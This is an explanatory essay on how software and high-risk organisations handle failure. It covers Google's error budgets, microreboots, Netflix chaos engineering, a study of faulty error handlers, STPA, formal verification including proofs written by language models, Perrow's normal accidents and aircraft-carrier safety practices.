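Google treats its availability target as both a minimum and a maximum. People reach its services through phones and networks that are less reliable than the services, so they wouldn't notice a further improvement. Each improvement may cost 100 times as much as the previous one. For a service with $1 million in revenue, going from 99.9% to 99.99% availability is worth about $900, so Google would do it only if it cost less than that. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it gave the site a lower target than its business products because rapid development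 mattered more for YouTube.

Google acknowledges that the system works only if reliability engineers have the authority to stop releases. Teams may also loosen the target when it holds back new features, so the limit is less strict than it sounds.

A more basic weakness is that a simple error budget counts every failed request equally. Google's guidance contrasts a contacts app that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. In the second case, taking the whole service down would be right. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* calls 100% the wrong reliability target for nearly everything, with exceptions for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes.

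Google has since moved some way towards anticipation. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) wrote that Google's products now have "losses that must never occur", such as privacy breaches and lost data. The error budget for these losses is zero, and rapid mitigation is not enough. Google has turned to hazard analysis, in which engineers search a design for dangerous states before anything fails. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on this work, subtitled "Beyond Reacting to Failure".

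### Recovery-oriented computing and the microreboot

Researchers at Berkeley and Stanford had worked out much of the reasoning behind fast recovery by about 2002, in a project called recovery-oriented computing. Fox argued in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* that engineers should treat hardware faults, software bugs and operator errors as facts to cope with, since decades of research had not eliminated them. In the project's surveys of the telephone network and large internet services, over half of the outages came from operator error, which better hardware would not have prevented.

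Fox illustrated the advantage of short outages over long ones with the auction site eBay, where a 280-minute outage affected most services in April 2002. Six minutes of downtime every week would have added up to roughly the same over a year, but each outage would have affected far fewer people and probably stayed out of the news.

Brown and Patterson also argued on commercial grounds that Internet companies were changing their products every week and had no time for months of testing. This argument is about what companies are willing to pay for, so it doesn't show that prevention is impossible. Fox conceded that the Space Shuttle's software had an excellent record, though it was expensive to maintain and hard to change.

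The project's microreboot experiments tested whether software could recover without a diagnosis. In their 2004 paper *Microreboot*, Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues described an auction site they had built from small components that could restart one at a time. They kept accounts, bids and login sessions in separate stores so that a restart would not erase them. Then they injected faults such as deadlocks, memory leaks and corrupted data while 500 simulated users browsed and bid.

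In one experiment, researchers injected three different faults, ten minutes apart, and compared two ways of recovering. Restarting the whole server program took about 19 seconds, and an average of 3,917 requests failed each time. Restarting only the faulty components took less than a second, and 78 requests failed while the rest of the site kept working.

Microreboots lose so few requests that they make up for poor detection. If the monitoring software ordered 49 unnecessary microreboots for every useful one, the 50 together would lose 3,900 requests, slightly fewer than one full restart. Candea and colleagues also found that the software could take up to 53.5 seconds to notice a failure before microrebooting and still lose fewer requests than a full restart that began immediately.

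Microreboots cleared most of the faults the researchers introduced, but could not correct wrong data. When the researchers replaced a value with another that looked valid, such as a different user's ID, someone often had to repair the database by hand. Such errors were also harder to detect. The researchers' simple detector missed a secretly altered bid, which they found only by comparing the site's responses with those of a healthy copy.

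The researchers chose the faults on advice from colleagues in industry because they found no systematic study of faults in live systems of this type. Their results therefore show how quickly a specially designed system can recover from certain faults, but not what share of real outages a restart would fix.

### Allspaw's claim and its exception

In 2010 John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, argued to web engineers in *MTTR is more important than MTBF (for most types of F)* that for most types of failure, recovering quickly matters more than failing rarely. Borrowing a comparison between two cars, he wanted websites to be like Jeeps, which are designed to be easy to repair because they are expected to get rough treatment. A Rolls-Royce rarely breaks down, and when it does, the owner can wait while the manufacturer fixes it.

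His argument was milder than his title. He wrote that since failures will happen, responding to them deserves as much time and energy as preventing them, and sometimes more. He made an exception for failures that should never happen, such as accidental data loss. The exception makes sense because rolling back to an earlier version of the software does not bring back a customer's order that the faulty version deleted, unless the order was backed up.

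The balance may also depend on the customers. One reader replied to Allspaw that start-ups forgive bugs that a company fixes quickly, while large corporate customers care more about how often a service fails and keep complaining in long, bitter meetings after the fix is out.

### Chaos engineering

Backup and recovery systems are idle most of the time, so they can stop working without anyone noticing. Brown and Patterson therefore proposed in 2001 that companies regularly test recovery code on the live system and put operators through "fire-drill" exercises. Netflix later developed a similar practice called chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a live system to see whether the rest keeps working. Its Chaos Monkey program, which shuts down servers at random, ran continuously on weekdays, according to *Chaos Engineering* (2017). Netflix also ran a monthly exercise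 called Chaos Kong, which simulated the loss of a whole region of data centres.

In *Automating chaos experiments in production*, Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019) explain how Netflix tests the failure of a single component, its bookmarks service, which records where each viewer stopped watching. If the service fails, viewers should lose their place but still be able to watch. To check this, engineers choose 1% of users at random and make every call to the bookmarks service fail for them. Another 1% serve as a control group. Each group has its own small set of servers, and the engineers compare how many videos start successfully in each group.

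Several rules limit the harm. Experiments run only from 9 AM to 5 PM on weekdays, when engineers are around to help. Together, the experiments running at any one time can affect no more than 5% of the traffic in any region. The software also ends an experiment early if too many viewers have trouble.

One such experiment revealed a small case of saturation. The engineers delayed a component's replies by about 900 milliseconds. Each call occupied a worker thread, a slot for handling one task, until it got an answer or timed out. Soon every thread was busy, and the component rejected new work. With ten threads, Netflix's default, a component can handle 200 calls a second if replies take 50 milliseconds, but only 11 if they take 900. The engineers fixed the fault by making calls time out sooner.

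These experiments are a form of anticipation, because engineers name a possible failure, predict its effects, and test the prediction before the failure happens on its own. Like any anticipation, they miss failures that nobody has thought of. Basiri and colleagues made a service return errors and found that the system coped well. But Netflix still had an incident that the experiment had not covered, in which all of that service's servers were missing from the internal directory that other programs used to find them.

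Engineers can also find faults without running experiments. Before Netflix could generate experiments automatically, its team had to collect the settings of many components in one place. The team found some inconsistent time limits just by comparing these settings.

Exercises like Chaos Kong are more like practice in responding to failures. When a region fails, Netflix's engineers redirect its traffic to the two other regions, a skill that is useful whether the cause is a fire, a bad release or something new. For both kinds of test, engineers only have to suppose that a part has slowed or stopped, and there are far fewer such failures to consider than possible causes.

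Engineers disagree about whether to experiment on live systems. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!*, a 2025 review of chaos engineering, found that some authors prefer separate test systems to protect users, while others reply that test systems behave too differently from live ones to be informative. Netflix can accept the risk to 1% of its viewers because the worst result is usually a film that won't start, but the same experiment on hospital equipment would be much harder to justify.

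### Do teams that work this way do better?

The best-known survey evidence comes from DORA, a Google research programme that each year asks people in software development how often their teams release changes, how long a change takes to reach users, how many releases fail and how long recovery takes. In the 2025 results, 16% of teams released whenever they wanted to and 24% released less than once a month, according to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What are the 2025 benchmarks for the key DORA metrics?*.

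DORA used to group recovery time with the release failure rate as measures of stability. In 2024 it moved recovery time into the same group as release speed, because the failure rate did not fit well with the other measures (RedMonk, 2025). Recovery time may fit better with release speed because teams often recover by releasing the old version or a fix, so the same tools speed up both releases and recovery. But a team's speed seems to be a poor predictor of how often its releases fail.

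According to Splunk's *State of DevOps 2025*, the 2025 survey also found that teams that used AI more tended to release faster, but they had more failed changes, did more rework and took longer to resolve problems. Splunk attributes this to testing and code review not keeping up with the faster pace. If so, a team that focuses only on releasing quickly may recover more slowly.

DORA's data have two main limits. Respondents estimate recovery time from memory and choose a broad range, such as "less than one hour" or "less than one day", according to Octopus Deploy's *How to measure mean time to resolve*. A team that cuts its recovery time from 50 minutes to five would give the same answer. The findings are also only correlations. Companies that recover quickly may have more money, more experienced engineers and better tests, and any of these could explain their results.

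### Why average repair times mislead

Engineers have also found it hard to draw conclusions from incident records, though these should be more reliable than memory. In October 2017 Allspaw added a correction to the top of his article, saying that averaging repair times "makes absolutely no sense" because incidents are too different to compare, and the moment when one starts is "infinitely negotiable". The Waymo incident, for example, could start with the first dark signals or with the surge in requests five hours later. Allspaw still thought that recovery time mattered more than time between failures, but that claim is harder to test without averages.

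Nash (2022), in *Tales from the VOID*, argues that average repair time is unreliable, using data from the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID). Most incidents are fairly short and a few are extremely long, so the average depends heavily on those few. VOID collects public incident reports, and by late 2021 it held 1,803 of them from 598 organisations, according to ITOps Times. The following year, Verica reported on nearly 10,000 incidents.

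Suppose a team has ten incidents in one quarter. Nine last 20 minutes and one lasts ten hours, so the average is 78 minutes. If all ten incidents in the next quarter last 20 minutes, the average falls by 74%. The manager might credit a new alerting tool, but the team may just have been lucky to avoid a long outage.

The average can also hide a real improvement. In his 2021 simulations, Davidovič took incident data from three companies and made the incidents shorter. The average repair time still got worse in 38% of the simulations for the first company, 40% for the second and 20% for the third, according to Blameless' *What are MTTx metrics good for*.

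The third company had by far the most incidents, with 2,186 against 798 and 350 for the others, according to conference slides published by USENIX, a computing association. A larger sample makes the average steadier, but a company can only gather one quickly if it has frequent failures. A team that prevents most of its failures may never have enough incidents to tell whether its response is improving.

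Managers can make matters worse by setting targets for these numbers. De Vesine and Luck, in *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, warn that average recovery times and incident counts create "perverse incentives". For example, a team could lower its average recovery time by recording many trivial incidents that it fixed in a minute. An error budget avoids some of these problems because it adds up failed requests, so nobody has to decide when an incident began or how many incidents occurred. However, one long outage can still dominate the total.

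Repair time is also a poor measure of whether a team can handle surprises. According to the slides, two incidents of the same length can differ greatly in how surprising and uncertain they are. A team could lower its average repair time by rolling back familiar faults sooner, without getting any better at handling unfamiliar failures.

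## The case that most serious failures can be found in advance

Incident records show how long outages lasted, but to judge whether anyone could have prevented them, researchers have to read the code that failed and work out what would have stopped the failure. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) did this in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* for five widely used programs that store or process data across many computers, including the database HBase and the file system HDFS. Their paper is probably the best evidence for anticipation in software, though some of its findings support monitoring with fast response.

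### What 198 failures had in common

Yuan and colleagues randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users had reported since 2010. They read the discussions, logs and code for each one, and reproduced 73. They classed 48 of the 198 as catastrophic because all or most users lost access to the system or lost their data.

In 92% of the catastrophic cases, the software detected and signalled a non-fatal error, then handled it badly. The code that runs when an operation fails is called an error handler. One error handler in HBase dealt with failures in splitting an oversized section of a table in two. When a split failed, the handler only wrote a line in the log. HBase had removed the old section from its index but had not created the new ones, so users lost the data.

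| What was wrong | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| The handler caught too many kinds of error and shut the system down | 8% |
| The handler contained a note such as "TODO" | 2% |
| The handler had another fault that any test of its code would expose | 23% |
| The handler had a complex bug | 34% |
| Error handling was not to blame | 8% |

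The first three rows, which total 35%, are mistakes that a reviewer could spot without knowing the system. One handler with a "TODO" note in it later left jobs hanging on a cluster of 4,000 machines, and a user had to log in to every machine to try to clear them. The handlers in the fourth row, another 23%, were so wrong that they would have failed the first time anyone tested them. In total, simple testing or review of error handlers could have caught 58% of the catastrophic failures.

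Of the 198 failures, 98% could occur on three machines or fewer, so engineers did not need a copy of a data centre to find them. Developers could reproduce 77% of all the failures with a unit test, a small automated test of one part of a program.

### Unforeseeable sequences and missing safeguards

Other findings in the paper support the sceptics. About 77% of the failures needed more than one event to set them off, and in 88% of those the order of the events mattered. In one HDFS failure, a user uploaded data and then added to it, and then an operator started another machine. Each step was routine, but in that order they left HDFS unable to make a backup copy of the data. Developers had tested all five programs heavily, with unit tests, deliberately injected errors and automatic bug finders. Yuan and colleagues doubted that more testing of this kind would expose the remaining faults, partly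 because 38% of the failures occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time.

The sequence of events that leads to a failure may be unforeseeable even though the missing safeguard is easy to find. If a system can experience 1,000 different events, there are almost a billion possible sequences of three different events, too many to test. But HDFS contained only 2,652 error handlers, which an engineer could review in 44 hours at one minute each.

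In another HBase failure, one server took over a section of a table and died, a second server took over the same section, and an unlucky overlap between these steps produced a rare error. The handler for that error shut down the entire cluster. A tester was unlikely to hit this sequence by chance, but could have forced the error directly and seen the cluster shut down. Yuan and colleagues recommended testing this way, starting from each handler and working backwards to a test that reaches it.

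Their results support Cook's claim that combinations of faults are hard to predict. But in more than half of the catastrophic cases, one of the faults was a plainly defective handler that engineers could have fixed without predicting the combination.

The 34% with complex bugs fit Cook's account better. In one case, a computer with faulty memory reported that almost all the data it read was corrupt. HDFS accepted the reports without checking and marked good data as permanently lost for everyone. The handler worked for ordinary corruption, but its developers had not considered that the reporting computer might be faulty. Yuan and colleagues offered no method for finding such bugs.

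### Aspirator and the problem of hindsight

These bugs might look trivial only in hindsight, so Yuan and colleagues wrote a program, Aspirator, that looks for the three patterns. It scans Java programs without running them and lists every error handler that is empty or only writes to the log, contains a "TODO" or "FIXME" note, or shuts the system down after catching too broad a class of errors.

They first ran Aspirator on the failures they had already studied and found that it could have prevented 33% of the catastrophic ones in the four systems written in Java. This is weak evidence, because they had drawn Aspirator's rules from those same failures.

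Running Aspirator on code that had not yet failed in these ways was a better test. Yuan and colleagues took the latest stable versions of nine systems, most of which already used advanced bug finders. Aspirator took less than 15 seconds on each. It found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices, and raised 115 false alarms. The researchers reported 171 of the bugs and bad practices to the developers, who fixed or confirmed 143 and rejected 17.

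Some developers had misjudged their own code. One empty handler in HBase carried the comment "Will never happen". The error could happen if a number outgrew the space reserved for it, and ignoring the error could have lost data. When the researchers ran Aspirator on its own code, they found five empty handlers they had written themselves.

People found these bugs in advance, but it is less clear how many outages the fixes prevented. Four of the new bugs could have brought down a whole cluster, but Aspirator cannot distinguish dangerous warnings from harmless ones, and many of the faults might have stayed in the code for years without causing a failure. One developer replied, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception." To measure the benefit, someone would have to fix the warnings in some systems, leave them in others, and compare the outages that followed.

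### How far the results apply

The sample has only 48 catastrophic failures, so the usual margin of error around 58% is about 14 percentage points, and the true share could be anywhere from 44% to 72%. HBase alone accounted for 21 of the 48 failures.

Brooker and Desai of Amazon wrote in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (2025) that many engineers who heard the 92% figure were surprised it wasn't higher. Error handlers are more complicated than the code for normal operation and seldom run, so they get less testing. Amazon now sells a service for deliberately injecting faults into systems, and it ran 733 such experiments for its shopping site before its 2024 Prime Day sale. This evidence is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' findings but does not replicate their study.

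An older study cited in the paper found a much weaker version of the same tendency. In an IBM operating system of the late 1980s, faulty error recovery caused 21% of all failures and 36% of high-impact ones. The share may be larger in systems like HBase because they are built to survive the loss of a machine, so a single fault should rarely bring one down unless the recovery code fails too.

A more serious limit is that the sample covers only software bugs, not whole organisations. Yuan and colleagues drew their cases from developers' bug-tracking databases. Users tend to report wrong settings in discussion forums, which the researchers left out, and they drew no conclusions about how common each cause is. Fox's surveys had traced over half of outages to operator error. If bugs caused 40% of a company's serious outages and simple tests caught 58% of those, the company would prevent about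 23% of the total, which is a large benefit for a few weeks' work but less than half of serious failures.

Handlers that look correct individually can also cause failures when they act together. Developers repaired the HBase handler that lost data by making it retry the split. Retrying is sensible for one operation, but Brooker and Desai warn that the common advice to retry several times after a timeout can lead to a metastable failure, an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has ended. Suppose a service can answer 1,500 requests a second and normally gets 1,000. If a brief fault delays its answers and every user's software makes three attempts, 3,000 requests arrive each second. The service then stays overloaded after the fault ends, because its late answers keep causing retries.

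Yuan and colleagues count a 2011 Amazon outage as a case of bad error handling. Machines that had lost contact with their backups kept searching for new ones without slowing down, which added traffic to an already overloaded network. A reviewer who read only the error-handling code might well have approved it.

### STPA: searching for unsafe interactions

To find failures like that in advance, engineers need to study how the parts of a system, including the people, affect one another. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. It comes from the work of Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who rejects the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that accidents are inevitable in some systems.

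Patterson's calculations for a disk system needed a failure rate for every part, but nobody has such a rate for misunderstandings between teams. STPA needs no probabilities. It treats safety as a control problem, in which people or software must keep a process within safe limits. Accidents happen when they give an instruction that is wrong for the situation or fail to give one that is needed.

Klein (2025), a reliability engineer at Google, introduced the method in a set of slides with a warm-up question about why a live service would not be rolled back. The online shop with the faulty checkout page can serve as an example.

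The analysts begin with the losses they will not accept. For the shop, one such loss might be taking customers' money without recording their orders. The dangerous state that could lead to this loss is one in which a faulty version of the page is handling live payments.

Next they draw the control structure. In the workshop *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026) asked participants analysing Google's incident response to look for a controlled process, a controller, control actions and feedback. Here the checkout service is the controlled process, and the on-call engineer is its controller. Rolling back is one of the engineer's control actions, and alerts and graphs provide the feedback.

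The third step is to ask how each control action could be unsafe. STPA has four standard prompts for this.

| Prompt | Applied to rolling back the checkout page |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes the action when it is needed | The faulty version goes on taking payments |
| Someone takes it when it is unsafe | The old version cannot read orders that the new one has saved |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The engineer rolls back before pausing automatic releases, which install the faulty version again |
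| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The rollback reaches only two of the shop's three regions |

Finally, the analysts ask why each of these might happen. The engineer might not roll back because the alerts monitor the servers but not the payments, because another team seems to be dealing with the problem, or because the rollback tool needs a login service that the release has broken. Each reason suggests a fix, such as a way to run the tool without the login service. The analysts find all this without guessing what bug the checkout page might contain.

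The same prompts would have been useful for Waymo. If analysts had treated a remote worker's reply as a control action, the third prompt would have led them to ask what a car does when the reply comes too late. They would still have had to notice that hundreds of late replies might block a city's streets.

Google became interested in STPA because it believed its older methods focused on the wrong thing. Falzone and Treynor Sloss wrote that Leveson's framework shifts attention from the failure of individual components to the interactions between them. Google uses STPA to anticipate problems and a companion method, CAST, to investigate incidents afterwards. In Google's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, an engineer who used to test computer chips recalls a senior colleague's advice to put on an "evil" hat and throw the unexpected at the design. The engineer found it hard to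 know where to begin, and STPA provides a starting point.

In *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, Klein reports that his team has prevented major incidents by applying the method during design. He says that in one project it revealed critical flaws that traditional methods had missed, which saved months of rework. Klein is an engineer who teaches and promotes STPA, and his claim about prevented incidents is hard to check because an outage that never happened leaves no record. The design flaws are better evidence because other engineers can inspect them.

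Klein's slides also describe the output as a comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss, which is an overstatement. If the analysts leave the automatic release system off their drawing, they will miss every hazard it creates. Because the method uses no probabilities, it also doesn't show which of 200 hazards to fix first. Google has been adapting STPA to make it more practical and efficient for commercial software, according to *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, a Google podcast episode.

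Still, STPA is a good reply to Wildavsky's complaint that people can imagine endless harms. A shop may face thousands of possible causes of trouble, but it probably has fewer than ten losses it could not tolerate, and STPA analysts work backwards from those.

### Formal verification at Amazon

STPA depends on people to think of the dangerous cases, but a computer can search for them when the danger lies in the order of events inside software. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a design or program obeys a stated rule in every case, not only in the cases someone has tested.

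Suppose two computers sell tickets for a theatre with one seat left. Each checks that the seat is free and then sells it. These four steps can happen in six orders. In two of them, one computer finishes before the other begins, so the seat is sold only once. In the other four, both computers check before either sells, so two people buy the same seat. A test that makes one sale at a time will never reveal this fault. A model checker is a program that explores every possible sequence of steps in a simplified model of a system. It finds the fault at once and prints a sequence that causes it.

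Yuan and colleagues thought ordinary testing would miss this kind of fault. The number of possible orders grows very quickly, though. Two programs with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three in more than five trillion. Model checkers save work by skipping situations they have already explored, but engineers still have to leave most of the real system's detail out of the model. The finding that three machines were enough for 98% of failures suggests that small models can contain most of the faults that matter.

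Engineers at Amazon's cloud business have used model checking since 2011, as Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015) described in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*. The engineers wrote their models in TLA+, a language close to mathematics, and caught subtle bugs before release. Many colleagues found TLA+ hard to learn, so Amazon turned to P, in which programmers describe a system as a set of machines that send each other messages.

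Brooker and Desai give the example of Amazon's S3 storage service. For years, a customer who saved a file and read it straight back might get the old version. To guarantee the new version, engineers had to change the index that S3 uses to find files, and mistakes there could have affected a huge number of customers. They modelled the new design in P and removed several bugs before release. Engineers have also used a model checker to reproduce the fault behind Amazon's large outage of October 2025, but only after the outage.

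Verification can also make software faster. While modelling Aurora, a database, Amazon's engineers found they could cut the messages needed to save a change from two network round trips to one and a half without making it less safe. In another project, they sped up a common encryption method by as much as 94% on one of Amazon's processors and proved that the faster code was still correct. Brooker and Desai report that engineers are more willing to try a risky improvement when they can check it, whereas Wildavsky assumed that prevention reduces innovation.

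### Proofs for 123 libraries

Amazon checked the designs of most of these systems, not the finished programs. A proof about the finished program is stronger, because programmers can make mistakes when they turn a sound design into code, but it has also taken far more work. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating system kernel. Amazon reserved such proofs for critical boundaries, such as the code that keeps one customer's virtual machine from interfering with the computer it runs on.

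Language models have reduced the work needed to verify software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers from the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem described how the model Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs reuse). The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

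The researchers started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any crash it. All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs such tests continuously. Even a fast fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A 16-byte input can take about 3 × 10^38 different values, so a machine that tried a billion a second would need far longer than the age of the universe to try them all. The researchers turned each test into a mathematical statement that the program finishes normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude proved the statement for 239 test programs.

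Nobody has to trust Claude for this to work, because a separate program, the proof checker, examines every step and rejects any proof that contains a mistake. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that this makes proofs an ideal job for language models, since a model that writes nonsense just has to try again.

Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026). One was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs could make the program write past the end of its allotted memory. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used AI agents to translate parts of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into a language for proofs. With 16% done, they had 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that could crash the program or corrupt its memory.

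These results strengthen the answer to the hindsight objection, because a proof doesn't need a list of past bugs. If a program can break the stated rule in any way, the proof cannot be completed, and the person or model writing it has to find out why. Aspirator's rules, by contrast, came from old failures, so a sceptic could say that it found only more bugs of a familiar type.

### What a proof covers

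A proof covers one statement about one version of a program, under stated assumptions. The library proofs assume that the program does one thing at a time, loads no code while it runs, and runs on a RISC-V processor, with the hardware and the Linux operating system both behaving as expected, so they would not cover the computer with faulty memory that misled HDFS. Most servers also use a different type of processor, x86. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof for a complete x86 program.

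The statement being proved may leave out what users care about. A calendar library could be proved never to crash and still put every meeting on the wrong day. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that faults like this, where a program runs smoothly but does the wrong thing, rarely set off the alarms that automated tools rely on. To rule them out, someone has to write down what the program should do.

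*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove key security guarantees for the compiled encryption code behind the Signal messaging app. One guarantee is that an attacker who breaks in today cannot read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a program checked. The proof relies on about 26,000 lines that describe the guarantees and the processor. People have to read those lines because no program can confirm that they match what people meant.

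*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) concludes that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and what to assume. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells help with this, but the Signal figures support their conclusion. People now have to check one line for every 250 that the machine writes, and those are the lines where a misunderstanding would do the most damage.

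Even a perfect description of the software leaves out the organisation around it. In April 2026 thieves stole $292 million from KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency service, although every blockchain component that auditors had examined did what its specification required. According to Runtime Verification, the attackers got in through the systems people used to operate the service. Waymo's jam was a similar failure without an attacker. Engineers could have proved that each car stops and waits for a reply whenever it is unsure, and the cars would still have blocked the streets. Verification is therefore most useful for preventing failures inside a program, while STPA is better suited to those that arise between programs and people.

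Amazon's engineers continue to check a system after they have checked its design. In 2023 they built PObserve, which compares the logs of a running system with the behaviour that its P model allows. If the logs don't match the model, the engineers learn that the system has departed from the checked design, even if nobody anticipated the cause.

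## The case that some systems are too dangerous to run, and the reply from high-reliability organisations

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that with some technologies, engineers cannot foresee all the dangerous interactions they would need to design out, and operators cannot understand a failure in time to stop it. He thought society should redesign the most dangerous of these technologies or give them up.

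### Complexity, coupling and who should be in control

Perrow classified systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. On an assembly line the interactions are linear, meaning each step affects the next in a way that is easy to follow. In a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, a fault can cause trouble in a part that seems unconnected. Perrow called such interactions complex in *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia article. They are common where several parts depend on the same component, or where operators have to infer from instruments what they cannot see.

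In a tightly coupled system, the steps must follow in a fixed order without delay, and the only backups are those the designers provided. A dam is an example, because nobody can find a substitute for it once it has started to give way. In a loosely coupled system, such as a university, people can wait, change the order or improvise, for instance by finding another lecturer for a class.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
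|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms |

When a dam fails, the cause is usually one component that engineers can identify. In a nuclear plant, two or more small failures can interact in a way nobody expected, defeat the safeguards and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called this a system accident, or a "normal" accident, because the possibility is inherent in the system, however rarely it happens.

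Such systems also create a dilemma about who should make decisions. When interactions are complex, the people close to the equipment need the freedom to act on their own judgement, because only they can make sense of several odd little faults. But tight coupling requires central control, because events move quickly and only the people at the top can see the whole system. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organisation to do both. He found that risky systems usually leaned too far towards central control.

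### Three Mile Island as Perrow read it

In a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive a turbine. On 28 March 1979 a faulty valve let water into the equipment that cleans this second supply, and the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left two valves closed after a routine test, so no water got through. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened to release it but then stuck open. An indicator in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, because the indicator showed only the command sent to the valve.

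In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow counted four failures. He believed that the operators could have handled any one of them easily, and he explained how the combination misled them. Cooling water was escaping through a stuck valve, and emergency pumps had begun to replace it. No instrument showed the water level around the core, so the operators relied on the pressurizer, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure. Its readings were rising when they should have been falling. The operators feared that the tank would fill completely, which can damage the system. They therefore cut the flow of emergency water to about half, and over half of the core melted.

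The operators had very little time, because the steam generators in this design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in some others. So many alarms went off that the operators had to silence some, and at one point the computer's printout was an hour and a half behind. About 32 minutes into the accident, temperature readings from the core rose above 700°F, the top of their range, but the operators thought the sensors had failed, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. This was a reasonable guess in a plant where instruments often failed. A colleague who arrived about two hours into the accident saw what was wrong, which may have saved the rest of the core.

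The philosopher Daniel Little's *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow: "The system caused the accident, not the operators." Perrow thought better training would not have helped much. The industry trained operators for accidents with one main cause because the possible combinations of causes were almost limitless.

His own account contains the best evidence that the accident was foreseeable. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut the emergency water. The core survived because the plant was running at 9% of its capacity. An engineer from the reactor's manufacturer investigated and warned his company that other operators might make the same mistake. Separately, Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at another utility, described the whole mechanism in a report that reached the manufacturer 11 months before the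 accident at Three Mile Island. The manufacturer did not pass either warning on to the plant there.

Perrow replied that these warnings stood out only in hindsight. Utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety events a year, and some of the manufacturer's experts thought the operators at Davis-Besse had acted correctly. After the accident, the manufacturer told plants to keep the emergency water on. Within months, this advice proved dangerous at another plant, and the company largely reversed it.

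This reply explains why the company was slow to act, but Michelson had predicted this particular failure. The Davis-Besse report also mattered more than a typical one of the 2,000, because it described nearly the same failure. Three Mile Island is therefore good evidence that operators can be unable to understand an accident in time, but not that nobody could have prevented it.

### Which systems to give up

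Among complex, tightly coupled systems, Perrow was concerned with those that could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas of land. He would have shut down some of these. He wanted the owners of others to make them smaller, move them away from cities or loosen their coupling. For example, he saw no engineering reason to keep pools of spent nuclear fuel on top of reactors, where a failure in one could cause a failure in the other.

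Perrow recognised that such changes cost money. Canadian reactors were reportedly more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient. The US navy's reactors were small and didn't have to run continuously at high output, but American utilities scaled up the design to produce cheaper electricity. Perrow also wanted companies to pay the full cost of their accidents, so that dangerous designs would no longer look cheap.

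Perrow's argument directly challenges Wildavsky's case for trial and error, since people cannot learn from their mistakes if the first serious one is a catastrophe. But Wildavsky could reply that giving up a technology has its own dangers. Perrow pointed out in 1981 that the United States had more than enough spare capacity in other power stations to replace its nuclear plants. Much of that capacity burned coal or oil, which harms people's health even when nothing goes wrong, and anyone arguing for closing nuclear plants has to count that harm too.

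### How aircraft carriers avoid accidents

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's argument. They chose air traffic control, a Californian electricity company's grid and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. These became known as high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work for long periods with very few serious accidents.

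*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how young crews on aircraft carriers safely land jets on a short, moving runway among fuel and bombs, even though almost the whole crew changes every 40 months or so. One protection is constant checking. A landing plane catches a cable with its hook, and crews must set the machinery behind the cables for the plane's weight. If they set it for too heavy a plane, the hook can tear out, and if they set it for too light a plane, the jet can roll off the deck. As many as a dozen people around the ship listen for mistakes as the crews confirm each setting. By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had recorded 250,000 landings, with about a million settings, and had never lost a plane to a wrong setting.

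The Navy also has a practical answer to Perrow's dilemma. A carrier has a strict chain of command, but during flight operations people of different ranks negotiate and argue much more freely. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must stop the flights if something looks dangerous. Officers may criticise the decision later, but they won't punish a sailor for a false alarm. This lets the ship combine central control for planning with local control in an emergency.

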